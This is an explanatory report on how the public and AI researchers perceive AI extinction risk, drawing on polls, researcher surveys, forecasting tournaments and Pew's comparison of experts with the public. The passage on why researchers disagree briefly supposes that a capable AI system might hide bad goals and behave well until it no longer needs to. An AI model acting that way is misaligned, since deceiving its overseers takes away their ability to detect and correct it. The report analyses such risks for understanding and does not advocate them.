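Researchers have begun to apply Slovic's method to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses rating scales to study how the public weighs AI's risks against its benefits, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public's views with those of academic experts. The second paper notes that earlier research on many technologies found that the more useful people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is.

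Slovic explains that pattern with the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about a thing. People tend to think a technology with high benefits has low risks, although in reality high risk and high benefit often go together, since nobody keeps using a dangerous technology that is also useless. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) found that this inverse link became stronger when people had to answer quickly, and that telling people about a technology's benefits could lower their estimate of its risk, even though they had learned nothing about the risk.

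Some evidence suggests that an overall feeling of this kind shapes worry about AI. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life. That expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction from AI did. If worry follows general feeling, everyday experience with AI may do a lot to keep it low. In October 2025, 85% of Americans who had used a chatbot found it helpful, and someone who likes the program that drafts her emails may find it hard to dread what its successors could do.

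But many people do not fit the pattern. In the same poll, 60% thought AI would probably help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity, so at least 13% must have expected both. Quinnipiac also found that people who know a lot about AI are both more concerned and more excited about it, which counts against the idea that people have a single good or bad feeling about AI.

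Clearer Thinking's statistical model, which can look like a test of Slovic's ideas, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. lists the traits in the model: age, sex, education, income, class, politics, religion, place of residence and self-rated knowledge of AI. Using these traits to guess each person's level of concern would shrink your typical error by only 1 − √(1 − 0.08), or about 4%, compared with guessing the average for everyone. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and self-rated knowledge had no clear effect.

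The model included no measure of dread or general feeling about AI, so we cannot tell from it whether they matter. The result on knowledge is only weak evidence against unfamiliarity as a cause of fear. Slovic compared hazards, averaging over people, whereas Clearer Thinking compared individual people. Unfamiliarity might explain why AI frightens people more than cars do without explaining why one person fears AI more than another does. The sample of 403 also included only 10 self-described experts and one person who claimed no knowledge.

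Slovic also argues that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to base their answers on the image of a single oil-soaked bird, and extinction offers no such image. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to extinction, though fewer did when told to think about the long-term consequences.

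If the same holds for AI, people may not care much more about an AI disaster when told that it would kill everyone. None of the polls above varied the number of deaths, so they don't test this. They do show that the largest harm isn't the most widespread concern. In early 2026, 84% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, compared with 41% who were concerned that it would end the human race.

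Distance in time is easier to see in what people say about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these respondents named climate change. Respondents also said that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). One person pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

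"Not yet" is a good reason to wait only if there will be enough time to act later, and few respondents argued that there would be. They also pictured AI as it was in 2023, and it has changed a great deal since.

It is sometimes reasonable to deal with near problems first. Economists often give later losses less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss 30 years away counts for 1/1.05³⁰, or about 23%, of the same loss today. Ordinary discounting can justify some delay, but 23% of the loss of everyone alive is still enormous, so discounting alone can't justify ranking extinction below petrol prices.

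### What happens when people hear the arguments

If people rank AI low because they have never thought about it, information should change their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in the same survey before and after.

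The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean is the better measure of the change, because the median can move by a whole band when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band. Another 29 moved up and 6 moved down, a split too lopsided to be chance.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers.

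This audience was self-selected and already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers to be polite to the speaker or to show that they had followed him. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors. The second survey came straight after the event, so we don't know whether anyone still held the new view a week later. Still, the results suggest that an hour of argument can change the opinions of people new to the subject.

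Critics have worried about the opposite problem, that warnings about extinction work too well and draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

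In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about current harms. Whatever they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiment is better evidence than the Harvard survey because its sample was far larger and the researchers controlled what people saw.

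Their result applies to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers, which have limited pages, in legislatures, which have limited days, or in research funding. The same distinction helps explain the polls. People can become more afraid of one thing without becoming less afraid of another, but a poll that asks for their top two issues lets them name only two. A warning could therefore frighten many voters without changing AI's rank.

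### Shallow belief, or nothing to do?

Much of the belief may well be shallow. The share of people who hold it depends heavily on the question asked, and many of them also agree with statements that seem hard to reconcile with it. In April 2023, when 44% told YouGov that AI was likely to end the human race, 72% told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all. Roy Morgan asked Australians to explain in their own words why AI creates more problems than it solves. Their five main reasons were lost thinking skills, inaccuracy, environmental damage, misinformation and job losses. Extinction wasn't among them, although a quarter of respondents to the same survey had agreed that AI presents a risk of it.

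But other catastrophes also rank low, so AI's low rank is weaker evidence than it seems that people's concern is shallow. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June 2026 to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy came first with 34%. War got 3%, Iran 5% and foreign policy 7%, though more than half of Americans pick nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. Few people would conclude from those figures that Americans only pretend to fear nuclear war. Climate got 1%, though a third of Americans pick climate change as a likely cause of extinction. AI had no category of its own, so any mentions of it were probably among the 6% of answers under "other".

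People may rank these dangers low because they see nothing useful to do about them. An issue should affect a vote only if it matters and the candidates would handle it differently. A voter who thinks the chance of extinction is 30% whichever candidate wins has no reason to let AI decide her vote. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may also worry less about extinction than about losing a job because they can prepare only for the job loss.

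If people sincerely believe AI could end humanity, that belief should be reflected in what they want the government to do, and to some extent it is. Respondents who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which 51% of the public backed in April 2023. But their views on extinction were not reliably linked to support for a federal regulator. Agreement bias could also explain part of the link with support for a pause, since people who tend to say yes to any survey question would say yes to both.

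Researchers could test this belief better by giving each respondent five dollars and the chance to donate some of it to work on AI safety, or by measuring how highly voters rank AI in an election where the candidates differ sharply over it. If those who call extinction likely gave no more than anyone else, that would suggest their belief is shallow.

Each explanation probably fits a different group of people. Stricter questions tend to give figures of about a fifth: 20% called the destruction of humanity "very likely" in October 2025, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years in 2023, and 16% chose AI from the list of causes. The questions differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence. But about a fifth is a more believable estimate than 53% of how many Americans seriously expect a disaster, and the rest of the 53% may have done little more than agree with a pollster.

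*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that campaigners who want public action should talk about concrete harms, because messages about extinction won't build a movement. Hoes and Gilardi's results partly support this, since people care more about immediate harms. But catastrophic headlines still raised concern in their study, and neither finding shows what would make people act.

AI's rank may not stay low. A poll in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* ranked AI 29th of 39 issues for voters, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that voters opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they gave little sign of how much Republicans would suffer politically until the Supreme Court ended that right in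 2022. Jain thinks AI will stay a theoretical danger for most voters until they see its effects in their own lives. For most industries, voters in his poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

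## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

The typical published AI researcher estimates a 5% to 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, but individual answers range from zero to near certainty.

The newest evidence is a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In October 2023, only 35% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that researchers have become more cautious, though it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

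### The surveys of published researchers

The historical baseline for the odds of a catastrophe is the series of surveys that AI Impacts began in 2016. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 people took part in 2022. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 authors from six venues and offered each $50. They received 2,778 responses (15%).

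Almost every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. One asked them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other came in three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

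| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

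The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), to 10% in 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, found a lower median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the "future AI advances" question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% figure lies between the surveyed researchers' median and mean. Language models are trained on human writing, which includes many arguments about AI risk and probably reports of the survey, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

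### How 5% and 15% can describe the same people

Ten invented researchers could give these answers, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 25, 80

The ten answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 15% (150/10), and four of them are 10% or more. The real answers to the 100-year question have a similar distribution.

The median would still be 5% if the four highest answers had all been 95%, so it doesn't show how worried the more worried people are. The mean doesn't show how few people gave an answer near or above it. Seven of the ten gave less than 15%, and the person who said 80% accounts for more than half of the total. The share who said 10% or more counts an answer of 10% the same as an answer of 80%.

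The median better describes a typical researcher. A government with no idea which of the ten researchers is right has more reason to use the mean, because if it trusted one of them at random, the risk it was given would average 15%. But one person who answers as a joke or misreads the question can move the mean by several points.

### Question wording and missing replies

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so the risk from it can't exceed the risk from AI advances of every kind. Yet the researchers who received the question about control gave higher answers. The difference in means is 3.2 points, and its margin of error, from the spread of answers in each group, is:

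1.96 × √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 2.3 points.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the group made the same error as the YouGov respondents who feared extinction by nuclear weapons more than extinction in general. But the 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

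A bigger worry is that 85% of those invited never replied. AI Impacts argues that this can't have distorted the result much, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The bias would not have to be enormous to shift the median, though. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else (58/42), only half of all researchers would hold that view, and any stronger bias would pull the median below 5%. Response rates do vary this much between some groups. Women, for example, replied at about 66% of the overall rate. The share giving at least a 10% chance would change less, falling from 38% to about 33% with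 the same bias.

AI Impacts has good evidence that the result isn't driven by alarmed researchers being more likely to respond. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and people who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it. There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to work in the field, so surveys of researchers may miss them.

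### Trained forecasters give much lower odds

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over a few months or years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 88 of them together with specialists in a tournament on threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

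- superforecasters, 0.38%
- specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 2%
- AI specialists, 3%
- specialists in existential risk generally, 4.75%

The AI specialists' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is imprecise because there were so few specialists. Its 95% interval is 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

The AI specialists' 3% is not far from the 5% in the researcher surveys, especially since the tournament asked about literal extinction while the surveys also counted permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts warns that many of its respondents may be thinking of outcomes other than everyone's death. But different definitions cannot explain the gap within the tournament, because everyone there answered the same question.

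Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, give estimates closer to those of the specialists. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), their mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, but many of the same kinds of people have also predicted how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

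Todd joined a panel of forecasters in August 2025 and was more bullish about AI than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

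Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in pure mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again, and their median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Some experts had expected faster progress. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

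Forecasters got some things right. Most of them expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that the median forecast in another survey was 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%, though the median forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low.

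### What a poor record on speed implies

A forecast of extinction combines two judgements:

chance of extinction = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of extinction if it does

The recent record is mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. A superforecaster might have given a 0.38% chance of extinction in 2022 because she saw only a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If she now thinks such AI is certain to arrive by then, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still only about a quarter of the AI specialists' 3%. Timing alone could explain the whole gap only if she had originally put the chance of such AI this century at 13% or less (0.38/3).

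Her second judgement could also change. Faster progress leaves less time to find faults and write rules, so if she was counting on decades of preparation, she should raise that number too. A superforecaster's authority rests on her record, and if that record is poor on AI, her success with elections and wars is a weaker reason to prefer her 0.38% to a specialist's 3%. This doesn't make 3% right, because specialists also expected slower progress than occurred, and predicting benchmark scores correctly is little evidence that someone can judge whether humanity would survive.

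How soon researchers expect advanced AI seems to have surprisingly little effect on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### Why researchers disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)* splits the estimate into four component probabilities. Doing so makes it easier to see how people who differ moderately on each point can end up far apart. Here are two invented researchers:

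| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people exists by 2100 | 90% | 70% |
| If so, it pursues goals nobody intended | 50% | 20% |
| If so, people fail to notice and correct it in time | 50% | 20% |
| If so, humanity dies out or loses control permanently | 50% | 20% |
| All four together | 11% | 0.6% |

Anna's figure is never more than two and a half times Ben's on any one step, but her total is 20 times his.

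Researchers who disagree about timing mostly disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier developers, who may know more about what is coming or may have absorbed their employers' expectations.

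Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of Grace and colleagues' respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today, which is reasonable only if they expect to have time later. Some experts doubt that alignment is much of a problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises an earlier survey in which one camp sees AI as a tool that people can control and the other sees it as an agent that they can't. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine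 learning, puts it at effectively zero.

Ben's optimism about the third step depends on warnings that people can see and understand. One possible source is an AI system's own explanations of its choices, but 61% of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for those choices. If a system can't explain itself truthfully, its developers will have to discover bad goals from its behaviour, and a capable system might behave well until it no longer needs to. A researcher who expects small, visible failures long before a large one will worry much less, since each failure is a chance to fix something.

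Familiarity with the safety literature explains some of the disagreement too, but perhaps not much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the field's core concepts, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI gave only somewhat higher estimates of the risk than people who had not. However, 55% of surveyed researchers said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

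Even specialists in AI risk disagree about which dangers are most worrying. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% (3/24) would have chosen each risk.

### Do such probabilities mean anything?

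Insurers can calculate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no comparable records for calculating the chance that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe. Critics conclude that a p(doom) is a feeling expressed as a percentage, and that quoting it makes the feeling seem more authoritative than it is.

Humanity's past survival is little help in estimating the risk from AI. Laplace's rule of succession, the usual tool for events that have never happened, gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that something will occur in the next trial if it hasn't occurred in *n* trials. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without dying out, so the chance of extinction in the next century would be 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* puts the estimate from a naive use of the rule at around 1% at most. But almost all those centuries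 are evidence only about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. For centuries with superhuman AI, *n* is zero and the rule gives 1/2, which isn't a credible estimate either.

The critics' best evidence is an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts stresses that its results hold up across four different questions, but respondents answered all four in percentages, so the results don't rule out a similar effect.

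AI Impacts does have other replies. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny probability. Those who had thought longest about AI's impact gave slightly higher numbers, but they should have given the lowest if thinking about rare events makes people's estimates collapse. No one has tested the effect on AI researchers, who are more used to working with probabilities.

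The more general reply is that people have to make decisions without a known frequency. Whether a government leaves AI unregulated or halts its development, it is acting on an assumption about how large the risk is, even if nobody states a number. Grey and Segerie argue similarly for using subjective estimates to set priorities. AI Impacts adds that even rough guesses disprove the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

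How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety test is worth running whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%. A regulator then doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%. The disagreement between superforecasters and AI specialists doesn't matter to her either, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is above the threshold. But she does need to know that the risk isn't one in ten million, and the experiment with odds leaves some doubt about whether surveys can establish that.

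## Where do AI experts and the public disagree, and why?

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public, even though the typical researcher sees a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe. The two groups disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers, and they are about equally distrustful of companies and the government.

### Pew's paired survey

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison so far. It reports the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts to many of the same questions, asked between August and October 2024. The adults came from Pew's random panel, and the experts from a list of people who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some conferences were technical, while others covered ethics, business, or the use of AI in finance and government.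 "Expert" is therefore a broader term here than in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and includes people who study or sell AI without building it.

About 12% of the people on the list took part. Of those who did, two thirds worked at universities, 21% worked at private companies, 40% were students, and 74% were men. There is no census of AI experts that could be used to correct the sample, so the results describe only those who replied.

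| Opinion | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56 | 17 |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 15 | 35 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally than harm them | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
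| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74 | 17 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 |
| The government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56 | 58 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

The public is more undecided than hostile. On AI's overall impact, 49% of the public either expected equal amounts of good and bad or were not sure, compared with 29% of experts. A third of the public could not say whether AI would help or harm them personally.

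Experts share some of the public's concerns. Only 11% of experts thought AI would be good for elections, while 61% thought it would be bad, compared with 50% of the public. Similar shares of experts and the public worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% and 66%) and about biased decisions (55% of each group).

Experts and the public agree more about particular occupations than about jobs overall. In each group, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and somewhat more likely to expect fewer for lawyers, while the public was more likely to expect fewer for teachers and doctors. But for jobs overall, a third of experts thought AI would make little difference, and 19% thought it would create more jobs than it removed.

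### Divisions among the experts

Male and female AI experts disagree more about AI's future than men and women in the general public do. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to feel more excited than concerned about AI (53% vs. 30%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81% vs. 64%).

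The large majority of men in the sample therefore raises the experts' average, but not by much. If half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive impact would have been about 50% ((63 + 36)/2), still almost three times the public's figure.

Experts in industry and at universities gave fairly similar answers about AI's impact, with 63% and 55% expecting it to be positive. They disagreed much more about whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups had about equally low confidence in the government.

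### A less hopeful group of practitioners

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026), a smaller survey, found the same gap but much more pessimism on both sides. It compared 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) with 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people answer each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996.

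Among the public, 83% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Looking about ten years ahead, 77% of the public expected a negative impact and 10% a positive one, compared with 51% and 33% of practitioners. More than half of the public (56%) saw no area of life in which AI did more good than harm, compared with 21% of practitioners. Most people in both groups opposed letting companies train AI on public material without the explicit consent of the people who made it, practitioners by 64% to 31% and the public by 90% to 4%.

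The survey confirms Pew's finding that experts are more hopeful than the public, but not that most experts are hopeful. The answer options explain only part of this difference between the surveys. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and many did, so it is fairer to compare only those who took a side. Among them, 79% of Pew's experts were positive, compared with 39% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. For the public, the figures were 33% in Pew's survey and 11% in Loakman and Lin's.

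Since both groups were much more negative than Pew's, the cause is probably something they shared. Opinion may have worsened between 2024 and 2025, Europeans may be more pessimistic about AI, or people with strong objections may have been more likely to volunteer. There is some evidence that the volunteers were unusual. Tech Brew (2025) reports that a University College London (UCL) survey found 20% of the British public would let companies train on any publicly available data, five times the share in Loakman and Lin's sample. The UCL question may have put less emphasis on consent, but that is a large difference for wording alone to explain. The sample of practitioners was also small. Even if its 76 members had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 33% would be about 11 points. Pew's figures are the better guide to American experts in 2024, but they may well overstate how hopeful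 experts are elsewhere or now.

### How hope and a 10% risk fit together

Many AI experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, but the profession is still hopeful about it. These findings are compatible because they come from different questions. Pew asked what AI's overall impact would be, while Grace and colleagues asked how likely one terrible outcome was. An engineer might think AI has a 75% chance of turning out well, a 15% chance of mixed results and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. She could tell Pew that she expects a positive impact and tell Grace and colleagues 10% without contradicting herself.

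Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were both hopeful and seriously worried. Among the experts Pew surveyed, half thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause major harm to humans and 56% expected a positive impact, so at least 6% must have held both views.

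The two surveys also cover different periods. Pew asked about the 20 years ending in 2044. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. Someone who accepts that forecast could expect two good decades and a dangerous time afterwards.

People can think AI is both risky and useful, so some researchers now measure the two judgements separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, uses one set of questions for AI's benefits and another for its risks. Experts seem better than the public at separating the two. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Both groups tended to see less benefit where they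 saw more risk, but this tendency was much weaker among experts (a correlation of −0.30) than among the public (−0.64).

None of this makes a 10% risk acceptable. If a plane had a 10% chance of crashing, a passenger would be right to expect a safe landing but also right not to board.

### Does the public know too little?

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that AI researchers tend to think people worry about AI because they don't understand it. Social scientists call this view the deficit model.

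The public had less experience with AI. In 2024, 98% of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Experts also thought people used AI without noticing: 79% believed Americans interacted with it at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves.

The German ratings suggest that many people had not thought much about the statements they rated. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 and personal loneliness at −44, while experts rated them at −81 and −48. Few members of the public probably rated both statements, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. But people who had considered both would very likely have rated extinction as worse than loneliness.

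Young Americans use AI the most, but their concern about it has risen faster than that of any other age group. This suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of the gap, because if it were, people should become more hopeful as they use AI more. Still, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites some research in which familiarity with AI went with greater trust, and other research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

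What people know also matters. A computer vision specialist knows far more about AI than a nurse does, but perhaps little more about labour markets or the safety literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that participants who knew less about that literature tended to worry less.

The gap between male and female experts is even harder to explain by lack of knowledge. Both groups work on AI, yet they are 27 points apart on its impact, about two thirds of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Men and women may work in different parts of the field, with more women perhaps studying bias or ethics, and McClain and colleagues did not separate the effect of gender from that of area of work. Even so, experts can clearly disagree widely. Lack of knowledge probably explains much of the public's uncertainty, but we cannot assume that people would agree with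 the experts if they learnt more.

### Do experts stand to gain more?

Three quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that many jobs in AI pay very well, while other workers risk being replaced.

People outside the field who stand to gain from AI are also more hopeful. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48% of employers believed AI would create at least as many jobs as it removed, compared with 17% of the public. Employers may be more optimistic because automation can cut their costs, but they may also know more about their own hiring plans.

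If pay were the main cause, experts in industry should be much more hopeful than those at universities. The difference was only 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 or 8, so the true difference could be close to zero. University researchers, most of whom do not own a stake in a large AI company, were still more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive impact.

Academics can gain from AI in other ways, through grants, consulting and easier access to good jobs. People may also expect to benefit personally because they believe AI will be good for everyone, rather than the other way round. Self-interest seems to affect opinions of the technology less clearly than opinions of companies, on which industry and university experts differed by 21 points.

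### Did hopeful people choose the field?

People who think AI will ruin the country have a good reason to train for something else. If this kind of selection matters, experts should be hopeful from the start of their careers, and McClain and colleagues found that they are. Among experts under 30, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 54% of experts aged 45 and over and only 21% of adults under 30 in the public. The 36-point gap between young experts and other young adults is almost as wide as the gap between experts and the public overall, although many of the young experts must still have been students who had spent few years in the field and earned little from it.

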